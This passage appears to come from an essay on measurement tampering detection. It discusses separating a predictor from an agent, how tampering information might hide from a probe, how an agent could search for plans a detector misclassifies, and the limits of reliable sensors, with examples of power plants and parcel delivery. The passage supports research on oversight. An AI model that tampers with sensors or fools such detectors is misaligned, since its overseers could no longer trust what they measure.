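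Keeping the predictor separate from the agent could help. A predictor trained only for accuracy has to keep its information about tampering, because without it the predictor would wrongly predict a bad reading from a camera with a photograph over its lens. But it could still store that information in a form that the probe doesn't read, and the agent could still search for plans that the detector misclassifies. Roger and colleagues suggest testing detectors against agents trained to evade them.

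The approach also requires sensors that would be reliable if nobody tampered with them. In a review of Redwood's post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a researcher who had used the datasets doubted that such sensors could exist for most important tasks. Roger and colleagues give the example of a power plant, where meters can show whether it is generating electricity. They concede that the approach may not work for research whose value people can recognise only once it is finished. Parcel delivery is more like the power plant, because someone can eventually open the box and check what is inside.
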